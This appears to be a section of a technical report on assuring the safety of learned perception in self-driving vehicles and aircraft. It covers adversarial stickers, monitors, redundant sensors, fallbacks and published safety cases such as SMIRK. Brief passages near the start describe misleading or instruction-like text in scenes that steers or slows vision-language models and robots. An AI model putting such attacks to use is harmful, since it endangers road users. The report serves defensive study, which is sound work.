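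Part of the difference probably comes from a design the team found to be common in these cars. Once the car recognises a sign, it remembers the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, a sticker therefore has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. Suppose there are 20 such moments, the sticker works at each with a probability of 90%, and the moments are independent. It then hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of some attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time, the rates fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the network.

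The same memory makes the problem of false signs worse. If a poster had an independent 10% chance of fooling the network at each of those 20 moments, it would put a false sign into the car's memory on about 88% of approaches. Results from successive frames tend to be similar, so the real contrast would be smaller, but in the same direction. Developers who add such a memory to protect against missed signs should therefore rerun their tests for false signs.

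Developers can also retrain the network on images that contain deceptive patterns. This usually protects best against patterns like those used in training, and it can reduce ordinary performance, as it did for the small robot trained on deliberately distorted images.

Newer driving models may also read text in the scene. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, can follow written instructions and describe what it sees. It may treat words on a wall as information about the object next to them, or as an instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies household robots, reports that misleading text in images reduced the accuracy of 99 such models by an average of 26% on a benchmark called SCAM. Handwritten notes and text added by software had similar effects, so developers can do much of this testing on edited photographs.

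Text can also change what a machine does. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes how *CHAI* (2025) used text in a scene to influence a robot's actions. The 2026 paper itself examines text that makes a model reason longer than it needs to. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres further for each extra second it reasons before reacting. These results come mainly from research models and robots, and they don't show how often text would mislead a production vehicle.

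Making the model ignore text would not solve the problem, because a vehicle has to obey a handwritten "road closed" sign. The requirement has to specify which text the vehicle should act on, such as text on official signs and on boards that road workers hold. Testers should then put the same words on shop fronts, lorries and T-shirts. Without such a requirement, an assessor has no basis for judging whether a vehicle that stops for words on a T-shirt is behaving correctly.

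### Objects outside the class list

A recogniser can name only the classes its developers chose, but roads also contain fallen mattresses, loose horses and overturned trailers. It may fail to report such an object or assign it to one of the chosen classes. The public *nuScenes* detection task, for example, has no class that includes wheelchair users.

Many networks can confidently misname an object because of how they calculate scores. The last layer gives each class a number, and a function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. If a horse gets 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "car", the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a closer view doubles all three numbers, the "pedestrian" score rises to 0.98, although the horse looks no more like a pedestrian than before. In other designs the horse can be missing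 from the output, either because a "background" class gets most of the score or because the network scores each class separately and gives them all low scores.

If the requirement lists only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, a system that reports nothing when a horse appears still meets it, and the fault is a misunderstood requirement. Reporting the horse as a pedestrian is unexpected behaviour, but it may be safer than reporting nothing, because the vehicle will at least avoid the horse. Reporting it as a car is more dangerous if the planner expects cars to stay in their lanes.

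Testers can find both errors, missed objects and wrong names, by staging unusual objects on a track or adding them to photographs, and recording what the recogniser reports at each distance. They should count the two errors separately, because an average across objects would hide the difference. Developers can reduce both by training the network on a wide range of examples to report an "other obstacle" class. The planner must then handle that class sensibly, unlike Uber's software at Tempe, which assumed that "other" objects stayed where they were.

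If the recogniser reports every one of 300 kinds of object in a test, the rule of three puts the share of kinds it misses below 1%, but only if the 300 are a random sample of the kinds found on roads. Testers pick objects they can think of and obtain, so the true share could be much higher. Some vehicles therefore also try to detect unfamiliar objects while driving.

### Whether anyone can show that nothing is left

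The sceptical view is that nobody can show that a network that takes camera images has no unexpected behaviour. Tests cover a tiny part of the possible images, and good results in normal driving put no bound on how the network behaves when it sees a pattern designed by an attacker. Proofs cover only small changes to chosen photographs, and the usual proof for a recogniser still holds if the recogniser adds any number of false boxes. Saliency maps and probes find cues only for the images and concepts that people select. Cofer judged in 2023 that engineers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour for networks with a few bounded inputs, but not for images. That judgement still fits the evidence on all the types of behaviour described here.

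On the other view, the sceptic asks for too much, because the Innocuity property requires only that unrequested behaviour has no unacceptable impact. Engineers can therefore start from the outputs, which vary in far fewer ways than the images. Whatever the cause, a recogniser can report an object that isn't there, miss one, misname one or put one in the wrong place. For each of these errors, engineers can work out what the vehicle would do and limit the harm. If the planner never brakes harder than 3 m/s² for a stop sign that is not on the map, a false one causes a gentle stop, whether a billboard, a shadow or a planted trigger produced it.

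NHTSA used similar reasoning when it closed the Tesla case, relying on the lack of collisions and the low danger to drivers. In the Hyundai recall, however, sudden braking ended in four rear-end crashes. Engineers who argue that the harm is limited therefore have to test how the whole vehicle responds in traffic, with another driver close behind.

The two views differ most over whether engineers can limit the harm without knowing its cause. They often can when the recogniser reports an object that is not there. A missed object is much harder to deal with, because the planner gets no output to treat with caution. If a trigger or a printed jacket makes the recogniser miss a pedestrian, engineers need another source of information that does not share the weakness to limit the harm. Without one, the argument from limited harm fails for the most dangerous cases, as the sceptic claims.

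A low average failure rate also doesn't rule out repeated failures at a place somebody has chosen to attack. Suppose a recogniser misses one stop sign in 2,000, which the hazard analysis permits, and somebody then alters the sign at one junction with a sticker that can prevent recognition. Every vehicle with that network may now miss that sign on every approach, while the fleet's average miss rate hardly changes. A safety case should therefore state its claims about ordinary driving separately from its claims about deliberate interference.

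An assessor should reject a claim that a camera network has no unexpected behaviour. Developers can better defend a claim that a particular output, such as reporting a stop sign where there is none, occurs no more often than a stated rate in ordinary driving, and that the vehicle responds safely when it does. The supporting evidence should include the developers' searches for unexpected behaviour, how much effort went into each, and what they found, including the failures they fixed.

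The claim also depends on someone's judgement of which effects are unacceptable. That judgement can be wrong or go out of date, for example when a city with all its stop signs on posts starts hanging them from cables.

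## Monitors, second sensors and fallback while driving

Even thorough testing leaves some failures in a recogniser, so vehicles also carry safeguards that limit harm while driving. A monitor can check the images that enter the recogniser or the objects the recogniser reports, and a second sensor or network can detect what the recogniser misses. After a warning, the vehicle has to slow, stop or hand control to a person, and each response has its own dangers.

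### Flagging unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution monitor measures how far a frame is from the images its developers collected. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, compared eight methods that can do this on simulated road scenes. One of the best known, PatchCore, works by comparing small patches of the frame with stored ones:

1. Developers run ordinary driving images through a trained vision network. For each patch of each image, they record the list of numbers that the network's inner layers produce.
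2. They keep a representative selection of these lists, called a memory bank.
3. On the road, the monitor computes the same kind of list for every patch of a new frame and finds the closest list in the bank.
4. The largest of these distances becomes the frame's score.
5. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, which developers should set using ordinary images that are not in the bank.

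Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the bank holds (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), both from tarmac. A new patch of tarmac at (0.7, 0.7) is 0.14 away from each. A patch of a fallen mattress at (−0.6, 0.8) is 1.2 away from the nearest. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags the mattress, even though its developers never gave it a picture of a mattress.

On 1,850 frames, PatchCore reached an F1 score of 0.97, which combines the share of unusual frames caught with the share of alarms that were correct. It was poor at locating the unusual object, with an average precision for marking the right pixels of at most 0.09, while another method, Dinomaly, reached 0.66. A vehicle with PatchCore could slow down but would lack the object's location, which it needs to steer around it. The F1 score is also optimistic, because Genilotti and colleagues chose the threshold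 that gave the best result on the test images, and about 15% of those frames contained an unusual object.

### Why most alarms are false

Unknown objects are much rarer on real roads. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 contains one, and a monitor catches 95% of these frames and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A camera at 30 frames a second records a million frames in about nine hours. The monitor flags 95 of the 100 frames with an unknown object and 49,995 of the other 999,900. Only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct, and it raises a false alarm 1.5 times a second on average.

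A high F1 score overstates how much a monitor helps when unusual frames are rare. PatchCore would get an F1 score of 0.97 if it caught 97% of unusual frames and 97% of its alarms were right. If 15% of frames were unusual, it would wrongly flag about 0.5% of ordinary frames. At the same false alarm rate, if only 1 frame in 10,000 were unusual, about 2% of its alarms would be right.

Developers can make the monitor wait for several flagged frames in a row. In the same million frames, with the 95% and 5% monitor, the results would be:

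| Rule | Unknown-object frames caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged frame | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Three in a row, frames unrelated | 86 | 125 | 41% |
| Five in a row, frames unrelated | 77 | 0.3 | over 99% |
| Three in a row, nine in ten false alarms continue into the next frame | 94 | about 40,500 | 0.2% |

The last row applies the same frame-to-frame correlation to the correct alarms. An odd shadow that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably still be there in the next, so the two rows with unrelated frames misleadingly make the problem look solved.

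Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how much earlier frames help a monitor detect when a lidar recogniser has missed an object in the road ahead. The monitor bases its estimate on the recogniser's inner layers, and they set it to catch 95% of the frames with a miss. With a single frame as input, it wrongly flagged 82.6% of the other frames. With four it flagged 75.9%, and with eight, which spanned 3.5 seconds, 77.4%. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so about 18% of the four-frame version's alarms were right, compared with 15% for a monitor that flagged every frame. A simpler monitor based on the recogniser's own confidence did worse than chance, probably because crowded frames contain both more misses and more high confidence scores.

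At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames also adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres. Uber's one-second wait at Tempe used up most of the time left to brake. Bloomfield and colleagues had the opposite problem in trials with an automated golf cart, whose software sometimes classed an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close. One such error made the cart brake to a complete stop, because the software would not let it accelerate again until it had stopped. They proposed that the cart brake only after several brake signals in a row.

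A monitor with many false alarms can still detect lasting conditions. If it normally flags 5% of frames and then flags 60% of the 300 frames captured over ten seconds, the likely cause is fog or a dirty lens, and the vehicle can slow down. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a safety monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. Fog would come under environment and a dirty lens under health.

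### Unfamiliar frames and missed people

A recogniser can miss a half-hidden child in an ordinary street and find every pedestrian in an unusual one, so novelty is an imperfect sign of failure. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) used everyday photographs to compare monitors that flag novelty with one trained to predict when the recogniser will miss people. Each monitor rejected the images it classed as unsafe. The nearest-neighbour monitor measures the distance from a new image to the fifth-closest training image, so one odd training image cannot make similar ones count as familiar.

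Without a monitor, the recogniser found 64.3% of the people. It found 65.1% on the images that the nearest-neighbour monitor accepted, and 84.5% on those accepted by the monitor trained on misses. The monitor trained on misses compares the recogniser's inner layers with the output of a general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of failure. Both monitors had a false alarm rate of 5%.

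The advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as drawings and bad weather, where the averages were 34.2% and 32.8%. A monitor can also raise this score by rejecting crowded images, where people are easy to miss, but a monitor on a vehicle in a city cannot reject every crowded image. Developers should therefore test a monitor on the misses that matter to their vehicle and report how often it would make the vehicle slow down.

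Some monitors score each box the recogniser draws and flag the odd ones. They cannot flag an object that has no box, and recognisers often draw no box around objects outside their class list because they learn to treat them as background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tested one such monitoring method, VOS, on street images with unusual obstacles, and it found 16 of 557. They then used an image generator to add unusual objects to street photographs and trained a recogniser to report them as an extra class. This recogniser found 474 of the 557, with 471 false detections, and its mAP on ordinary classes fell from 42.2% to 40.6%. According to Genilotti and colleagues, every image in that obstacle set contains an unusual object, so the number of false detections on an ordinary road is still unknown.

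Out-of-distribution monitors therefore guard mainly against missing behaviour in unfamiliar conditions and unexpected outputs caused by unfamiliar objects. They do little to catch a misunderstood requirement. For example, the *nuScenes* images include wheelchair users, but the dataset's detection task has no class for them. A monitor with a memory bank built from those images would probably classify a wheelchair user as familiar and raise no alarm when the recogniser reported nothing.

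### Checking the output against time and logic

An output check flags object lists that cannot be right. The simplest kind compares successive frames, since a pedestrian does not move ten metres in a tenth of a second and a car in plain view does not vanish. A change in an object's class is another warning sign. At Tempe, the software's label for the woman had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before the impact. An alarm at the second change would have come about 83 metres before the point of impact, almost the 85 metres the car needed to stop gently. Whether this check would be practical depends on how often labels change harmlessly in ordinary traffic.

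Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a more general version. The software keeps a model of the scene, predicts what the sensors should pick up next, and treats a large difference as a reason for caution. If a car that it has tracked well disappears, the software might infer that an undetected vehicle is now hiding it, add that vehicle to the model and change lane. But this check cannot find an error that the recogniser makes every time. If the recogniser never detects white trucks against clouds, the model will not include them and will correctly predict that the recogniser will report none.

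Logical rules can check the labels in a single frame. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Each box around an object could have any of 41 labels for what the object was, what it was doing and where it was. The researchers wrote 243 rules about which combinations are possible, for example that a traffic light cannot be both red and green and that it cannot move. They then trained six networks, and at every score threshold they used, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule. One network labelled a traffic light red, then labelled it both red and green in the next frame.

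The 89% counts every broken rule, so many of the violations may be harmless, but a vehicle that stopped at each one would make little progress. Software has to repair the labels instead. If a light scores 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, and the threshold is 0.5, the software can keep the higher score and report red. If the scores are the other way round, the same method reports green, and the vehicle may drive through a red light. A safer repair reports red whenever both labels pass the threshold, although the vehicle will then sometimes stop at a green light with traffic behind it. The rule shows that the labels conflict, but not which one is true. Giunchiglia and colleagues argue that developers should also use the rules during training, and note that the training labels broke some of the rules.

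An output check should usually relabel an implausible object as "unknown obstacle" and keep its bounding box, because deleting the object can be worse than leaving it in. In the golf cart trials, the team put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, and the recogniser often reported a bed. They considered removing "bed" from the possible outputs, so that the next-best answer, often "car", would be reported instead. A rule that deleted every bed detected on a road would have left the cart with no detected object to brake for, and it would also delete a real mattress.

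Output checks can catch unexpected behaviour when the recogniser's outputs contradict each other, and missing behaviour when an object disappears and reappears between frames. They cannot catch a person the recogniser never reports, or an error that is plausible in every frame, such as a stop sign consistently read as a 50 mph limit. Comparison with a map might catch the misread sign. The checks also depend on how well the people who wrote their rules understood the road. If a rule allows pedestrians only at crossings, the check will remove jaywalkers that the recogniser has detected.

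### When two channels miss the same thing

A second channel is another path from a sensor to a list of objects. It can use a different sensor, such as lidar or radar, or a different network on the same images. Suppose two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000, and the vehicle reacts to any object that either one reports. If their misses are independent, the vehicle misses 1 object in a million.

If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a shared cause, such as mud over both sensors, that cause alone produces 1 joint miss in 10,000. The other misses coincide by chance at a rate of 0.0009², or about 0.8 in a million, which hardly changes the total. In general, if each channel misses a share *p* and a fraction *β* of the misses have a shared cause, the joint rate is *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 2,400 stop signs a year would miss about two signs a year with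 independent channels and about 240 with this shared cause. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because *βp* would stay the same.

Experiments with conventional software found the same pattern. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, adding a second, separately written program typically reduces failures 10 to 100 times, much less than if the two programs failed independently. One explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone, so separate teams make similar mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call it naive to multiply the two failure rates, and add that no feasible test can confirm independence.

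Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often different camera networks made the same errors, either missed objects or false detections, on images from a driving simulator. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which belong to the same family, were both wrong on about 16% of objects. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong on about 7%. If the errors within each pair had been independent, both networks would have been wrong on at most about 4%, given their total errors. A developer therefore gains more from a second network with a different design, but its errors are still not independent of the first network's.

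Detection performance also depends on the rule for combining the channels. Reporting every object that any network finds reduces misses but adds false detections, while reporting only the objects that all networks find reduces false detections but adds misses. With five networks, mAP was 0.56 under the first rule and 0.41 under the second, compared with 0.52 for YOLOv8n alone.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared a camera network and a lidar network on 187,544 labelled objects from *nuScenes*. The table gives the share of objects that each network missed, the share that both missed, and the share that both would have missed if their misses were independent:

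| Distance | Camera network missed | Lidar network missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

At every distance, the camera and lidar networks missed the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent, and nearly twice as often within 10 metres. These figures count single frames, include objects that were mostly hidden, and treat a badly placed box as a miss, so they are not the miss rates of a vehicle on the road. Still, the lidar network found more than two thirds of the nearby objects that the camera network missed.

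A shared cause can be physical. Gadd notes in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* that an obstructed view impedes cameras and lasers but has little effect on radar, though radar has its own errors from reflections. Developers can also create a shared cause by updating one channel. In another experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into clean sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 of 170,603 test cases wrong that it had previously got right. A retrained camera network could likewise stop finding objects that lidar misses, so developers have to measure the joint misses again after every update.

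### Cameras alone or several sensors

Some manufacturers rely on cameras alone, while others add radar and lidar. Supporters of the camera-only approach argue that only cameras can read signs and traffic lights, so every vehicle needs an excellent camera recogniser, and money spent on other sensors could go into improving it. More sensors also create more disagreements for the software to resolve. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the changing labels at Tempe partly on a particularly poor way of combining the sensors. Extra sensors can also introduce their own faults, as when a radar fault caused the false braking in the Paccar trucks. Yatbaz and colleagues add that fitting extra sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production vehicles.

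Using several types of sensor can help when the camera fails. Two camera networks of different designs still receive the same image, so glare that hides a pedestrian can cause both to miss them. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly. In Cao and colleagues' data, 20.8% of pedestrians were found only by lidar and 13.7% only by the camera.

By the rule of three, testers need about three million approaches without a miss to show that a single channel misses fewer than 1 object in a million. With two channels, they can aim for 1 in 1,000 on each, but they still have to show how often the two fail together. Showing that joint misses are below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 approaches without a joint miss, which is still a large test but a hundredth the size of the single-channel test for 1 in a million.

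The evidence favours adding a second kind of sensor to detect people and obstacles in the vehicle's path. This sensor helps much less with signs and traffic lights, where a second camera network or an up-to-date map is more useful. A vehicle with cameras alone could still be safe if its recogniser is good enough for an easy ODD, but its developer has to show a much lower miss rate for the camera channel than if a second kind of sensor backed it up.

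### Two channels with the same wrong requirement

Diversity between channels does not protect against a requirement that both teams misunderstand. Suppose the labelling guide leaves out stop signs held by road workers, which make up 1 in 500 stop signs. Two networks with different designs and separately collected images will both miss these signs if their labellers used that guide. The joint miss rate is then at least 1 in 500, twenty times the rate that the shared cause produced in the earlier example. The error is also harder to notice, because comparing the two networks will show no conflict.

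The second channel should therefore work to a different requirement. If the first channel reports objects from a class list, the second can report anything solid in the vehicle's path. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar simplification, in which the safety system ignores the type of object and puts a cautious margin around it. Such a channel would report a wheelchair user, a horse or a person crossing away from a crosswalk, even if the team behind the first channel had forgotten all three. It would not help with the road worker's sign, which the vehicle has to read to know that it should stop, so in that case someone has to correct the requirement.

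### Layers of defence

Many designs include software that checks every planned manoeuvre for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if this checker uses the same list of objects as the planner, neither will account for a pedestrian missing from the list. Of the eight ways of arranging the components that they compare, the strongest end in a simple backup, such as radar that triggers emergency braking, which engineers can build and verify by conventional methods, without machine learning.

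The three-layer design comes from nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes if the reactor leaves a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it. In a vehicle, the middle layer could be a second recogniser of a different design, with a checker on the planned path. Nobody can verify this layer to a high standard, because it relies on machine learning. It is meant to make the backup act less often. If the main system needed intervention once in 1,000 hours and the middle layer handled nine cases in ten, the backup would act once in 10,000 hours.

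The backup's responses are crude. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a cardboard box that the main system plans to drive over. The backup registers only an obstruction and brakes hard, whereas a middle layer could have changed lane earlier. They acknowledge that emergency braking covers only some hazards. In the American Automobile Association's tests, such systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions, which a missed stop sign is likely to cause. A backup that looks for obstacles ahead has nothing to react to when the vehicle drives past the sign without stopping, and may respond only when another car is already in front of it.

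Their final arrangement has several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, and a component that chooses between them. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a longer-range sensor could control the speed on a motorway. Engineers must also verify the component that makes the choice, although recognising a motorway is much easier than recognising everything on it.

### Slowing, stopping and handing over

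Slowing is the least disruptive response to a monitor's warning, and it reduces the distance at which the recogniser must detect objects. With a 1-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², a vehicle needs 63 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 32 metres from 40 km/h. If a monitor indicates light fog, slowing by a third therefore lets the recogniser find a stop sign at about half the distance. A false alarm delays the trip by a few seconds, so developers can set the monitor to be sensitive. But slowing gives little protection if the recogniser would miss an object at any distance.

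If the camera fails at 50 km/h, the vehicle travels another 46 metres before it stops, relying on other sensors or on its last view of the road. Engineers therefore have to make sure that one failure does not also disable the equipment needed for a safe stop.

A stopped vehicle can also be a hazard. A driver who comes round a motorway bend at 100 km/h needs about 156 metres to stop gently behind a car standing in the lane, so it is usually safer for a vehicle to continue to the shoulder or the next exit than to stop in its lane. A vehicle that loses its camera on a level crossing should clear the track first. In other situations, a vehicle must not move at all. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving car run by Cruise. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian for several yards while pulling over,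 which is a sensible fallback on an ordinary street but not with a person under the car.

Handing control to a person works only if that person has time and is paying attention. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels about 280 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to look up and understand the scene. The operator in the Tempe crash was watching television. Frequent false alarms would also make any driver less likely to respond. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it has to reach a safe position without waiting for a remote operator, who can help it choose a route once it has stopped.

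These responses limit the harm from a failure, but they depend on another device to detect it. People can also misunderstand the requirements for the responses. For example, developers who think only of collisions may require a car to stop whenever it is uncertain, even where it would block a fire engine. A robotaxi that does so may be meeting its requirement while endangering the people waiting for the fire engine. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders.

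## Making the safety case and keeping it true after release

Before release, the developers of a self-driving vehicle have hazard analyses, a labelling guide, test results and measurements of how well the monitors work. The safety case combines this evidence into an argument that the recogniser is acceptably safe, which no single item shows by itself. An assessor who did not build the vehicle can then follow the reasoning and find any steps that fail.

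### How claims, argument and evidence fit together

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the recogniser misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 stop signs by day on dry roads". The evidence might be a log of 6,000 test approaches without a miss, which is just enough by the rule of three. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The log supports the claim only if the approaches were independent, the routes represent the ODD, somebody listed the signs without using the recogniser's output, and the vehicle runs the same network as in the tests. Each condition is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

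Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and context. Paterson and colleagues supply argument patterns in this notation, which are diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but the researchers warn that reusing one where it does not fit can be dangerous. Engineers can also easily fill a blank with the title of a report that nobody has checked.

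### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the method behind the stop-sign requirements SR1 to SR3, has six stages. The developers fill in a pattern at the end of each stage, and the six completed patterns form the safety case for the learned component.

| Stage | What the developers must show | Failure it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The recogniser has the right safety requirements for this vehicle and its ODD | Misunderstood requirement |
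| 2. Requirements | Targets such as mAP keep the meaning of those safety requirements | Misunderstood requirement |
| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Missing behaviour, and misunderstood requirements in the labels |
| 4. Learning | The design and training suit the task, and the network passes the internal tests | Missing behaviour |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on images the developers have not seen | Missing behaviour, and some unexpected behaviour |
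| 6. Deployment | The network still meets them inside the vehicle, and somebody handles broken assumptions | Missing behaviour that appears after installation |

Stage 1 relies on the stated assumption that the safety analysis of the whole vehicle has already found the right requirements. If that analysis leaves out people who cross between junctions, as Uber's design did at Tempe, developers can complete all six stages and still produce a vehicle that hits someone crossing there. Paterson and colleagues therefore tell developers to combine AMLAS with a method that covers the whole system.

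In stage 4 of the example, the developers save time by starting from a network trained for a self-driving truck, because the two vehicles see similar scenes. The new network inherits whatever the truck's network learned from its training images, including any accidental cues or planted triggers, and the new team may never have inspected those images. An assessor should therefore ask for the history of the reused weights.

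Stage 6 covers moving the software to the vehicle's computer. In the example, that computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The rounding shifts the scores slightly, so a distant stop sign that scored 0.51 in the laboratory might score 0.49 in the vehicle and fall below the threshold. The developers therefore have to repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware.

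No stage of AMLAS is mainly about unexpected behaviour. The 2021 version at least required an "erroneous behaviour log" in stage 6, a record of the wrong outputs developers had seen or could predict. The 2025 description replaces it with a log of deployment assumptions. Developers who follow the newer version should keep both logs, because a list of assumptions will not include a billboard that the recogniser mistakes for a stop sign.

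### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS without the involvement of its inventors and published the resulting safety case, along with the software, the images and all 34 documents the method requires. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, and meets at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

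SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. Radar tracks an object ahead and estimates the time to a collision. If this is under 4 seconds, which at 70 km/h means within about 78 metres, the software looks at the camera image.
2. YOLOv5s, a small recogniser with about 7.5 million weights, searches the image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a monitor checks the part of the image inside the bounding box. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy marks the object as unfamiliar.
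4. If the object is familiar and passes some simple rules, for example that pedestrians do not fly, the car brakes fully.

SMIRK therefore does not brake for an unfamiliar object, whereas most monitors make a vehicle more cautious. The team chose this because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but cannot prevent a collision from behind when the car brakes unnecessarily. This reasoning works for a driver-assistance system, but in a vehicle without a driver nobody can brake for a pedestrian the system misses, so developers who copied the design would have to reverse the monitor's response.

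The simulator had eight human figures. The developers trained the network on three of them, and a separate team ran the final tests on 208,884 images of three others (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker), with some images of geometric shapes.

| Final test | Requirement | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
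| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. In the last row, SMIRK with its monitor passes only because their results table sets the limit at 3%. The requirement states that in 99% of five-frame sequences the network must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. SMIRK with its monitor fails the requirement as written, and the paper does not explain why the limit changed.

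The monitor also did more harm than the totals show. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for each false detection removed. Roughly half of the network's false detections were real children whose box was too small or too large, so braking would have been right. Almost all the additional misses were of the road worker. The paper reports results for males, females and children, and he was the only adult male in the final test. With the monitor, SMIRK missed him in 2,600 of about 67,600 images, up from 54. It missed the woman in 87 images, up from 74. The autoencoder's training data probably included no one dressed like him.

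In an earlier review, reviewers from the partner organisations noticed that the draft did not require SMIRK to recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The final document includes that requirement but sets no limit on how much recognition may differ between appearances, so a thirtyfold difference did not count as a failure. Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK also keeps treating it as unfamiliar. If the monitor rejected the road worker in the first frame, SMIRK would not brake for him at all.

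The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, which started at 16 m/s, hit them at 15.99 m/s. The car and pedestrian met after about a second, and full braking would normally slow a car by several metres per second in that time. Borg and colleagues count the test as passed because the requirement is only to begin braking. However, they say the system's purpose is to avoid the collision or make it less severe, so a tester who checks only the requirement will miss this problem.

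Borg and colleagues admit several gaps. The monitor was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off within 10 metres. The simulated scenes contain almost nothing except what the team put there, and the network needed images of cylinders in training before it could tell people from simple shapes. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the case excludes deliberate attacks. The industrial partners were unwilling to accept any appearance of liability, so the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what, although a safety case for a real vehicle needs someone to take responsibility for each claim.

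### The runway network

The FAA-funded arguments of July 2026 use a different structure. Paul and colleagues imagine a system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit with an input filter and a small neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line, and the flight management system uses the three sets of estimates to steer. They assume the highest level of criticality, at which a failure could be catastrophic.

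They make a separate argument for each of the three Overarching Properties:

- For Intent, engineers must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, that the training data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious examples, and that the filter keeps out images unlike the training data.
- For Correctness, they must show that the component meets its requirements on separate data. They test the network once after training and again on the aircraft's own computer.
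- For Innocuity, they list every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect. They then show that a requirement on the component, or on the part that receives its output, deals with each one.

The Innocuity argument starts from a list of harmful outputs, so nobody has to find an unneeded part of the network. But the argument depends on that list being complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge nobody can prove for a system operating in the real world.

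The downstream part, the flight management system, must announce a failure when the estimates of all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. If two units make the same mistake, they agree and the system announces nothing. A shared mistake is plausible because darkness affects all three cameras, and the example network's error measure is 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions. The training images also come only from a simulated camera on the right wing, so the other two units would see views that were not in the training data. In the version of the system without a pilot, somebody still has to specify what the aircraft does after the announcement.

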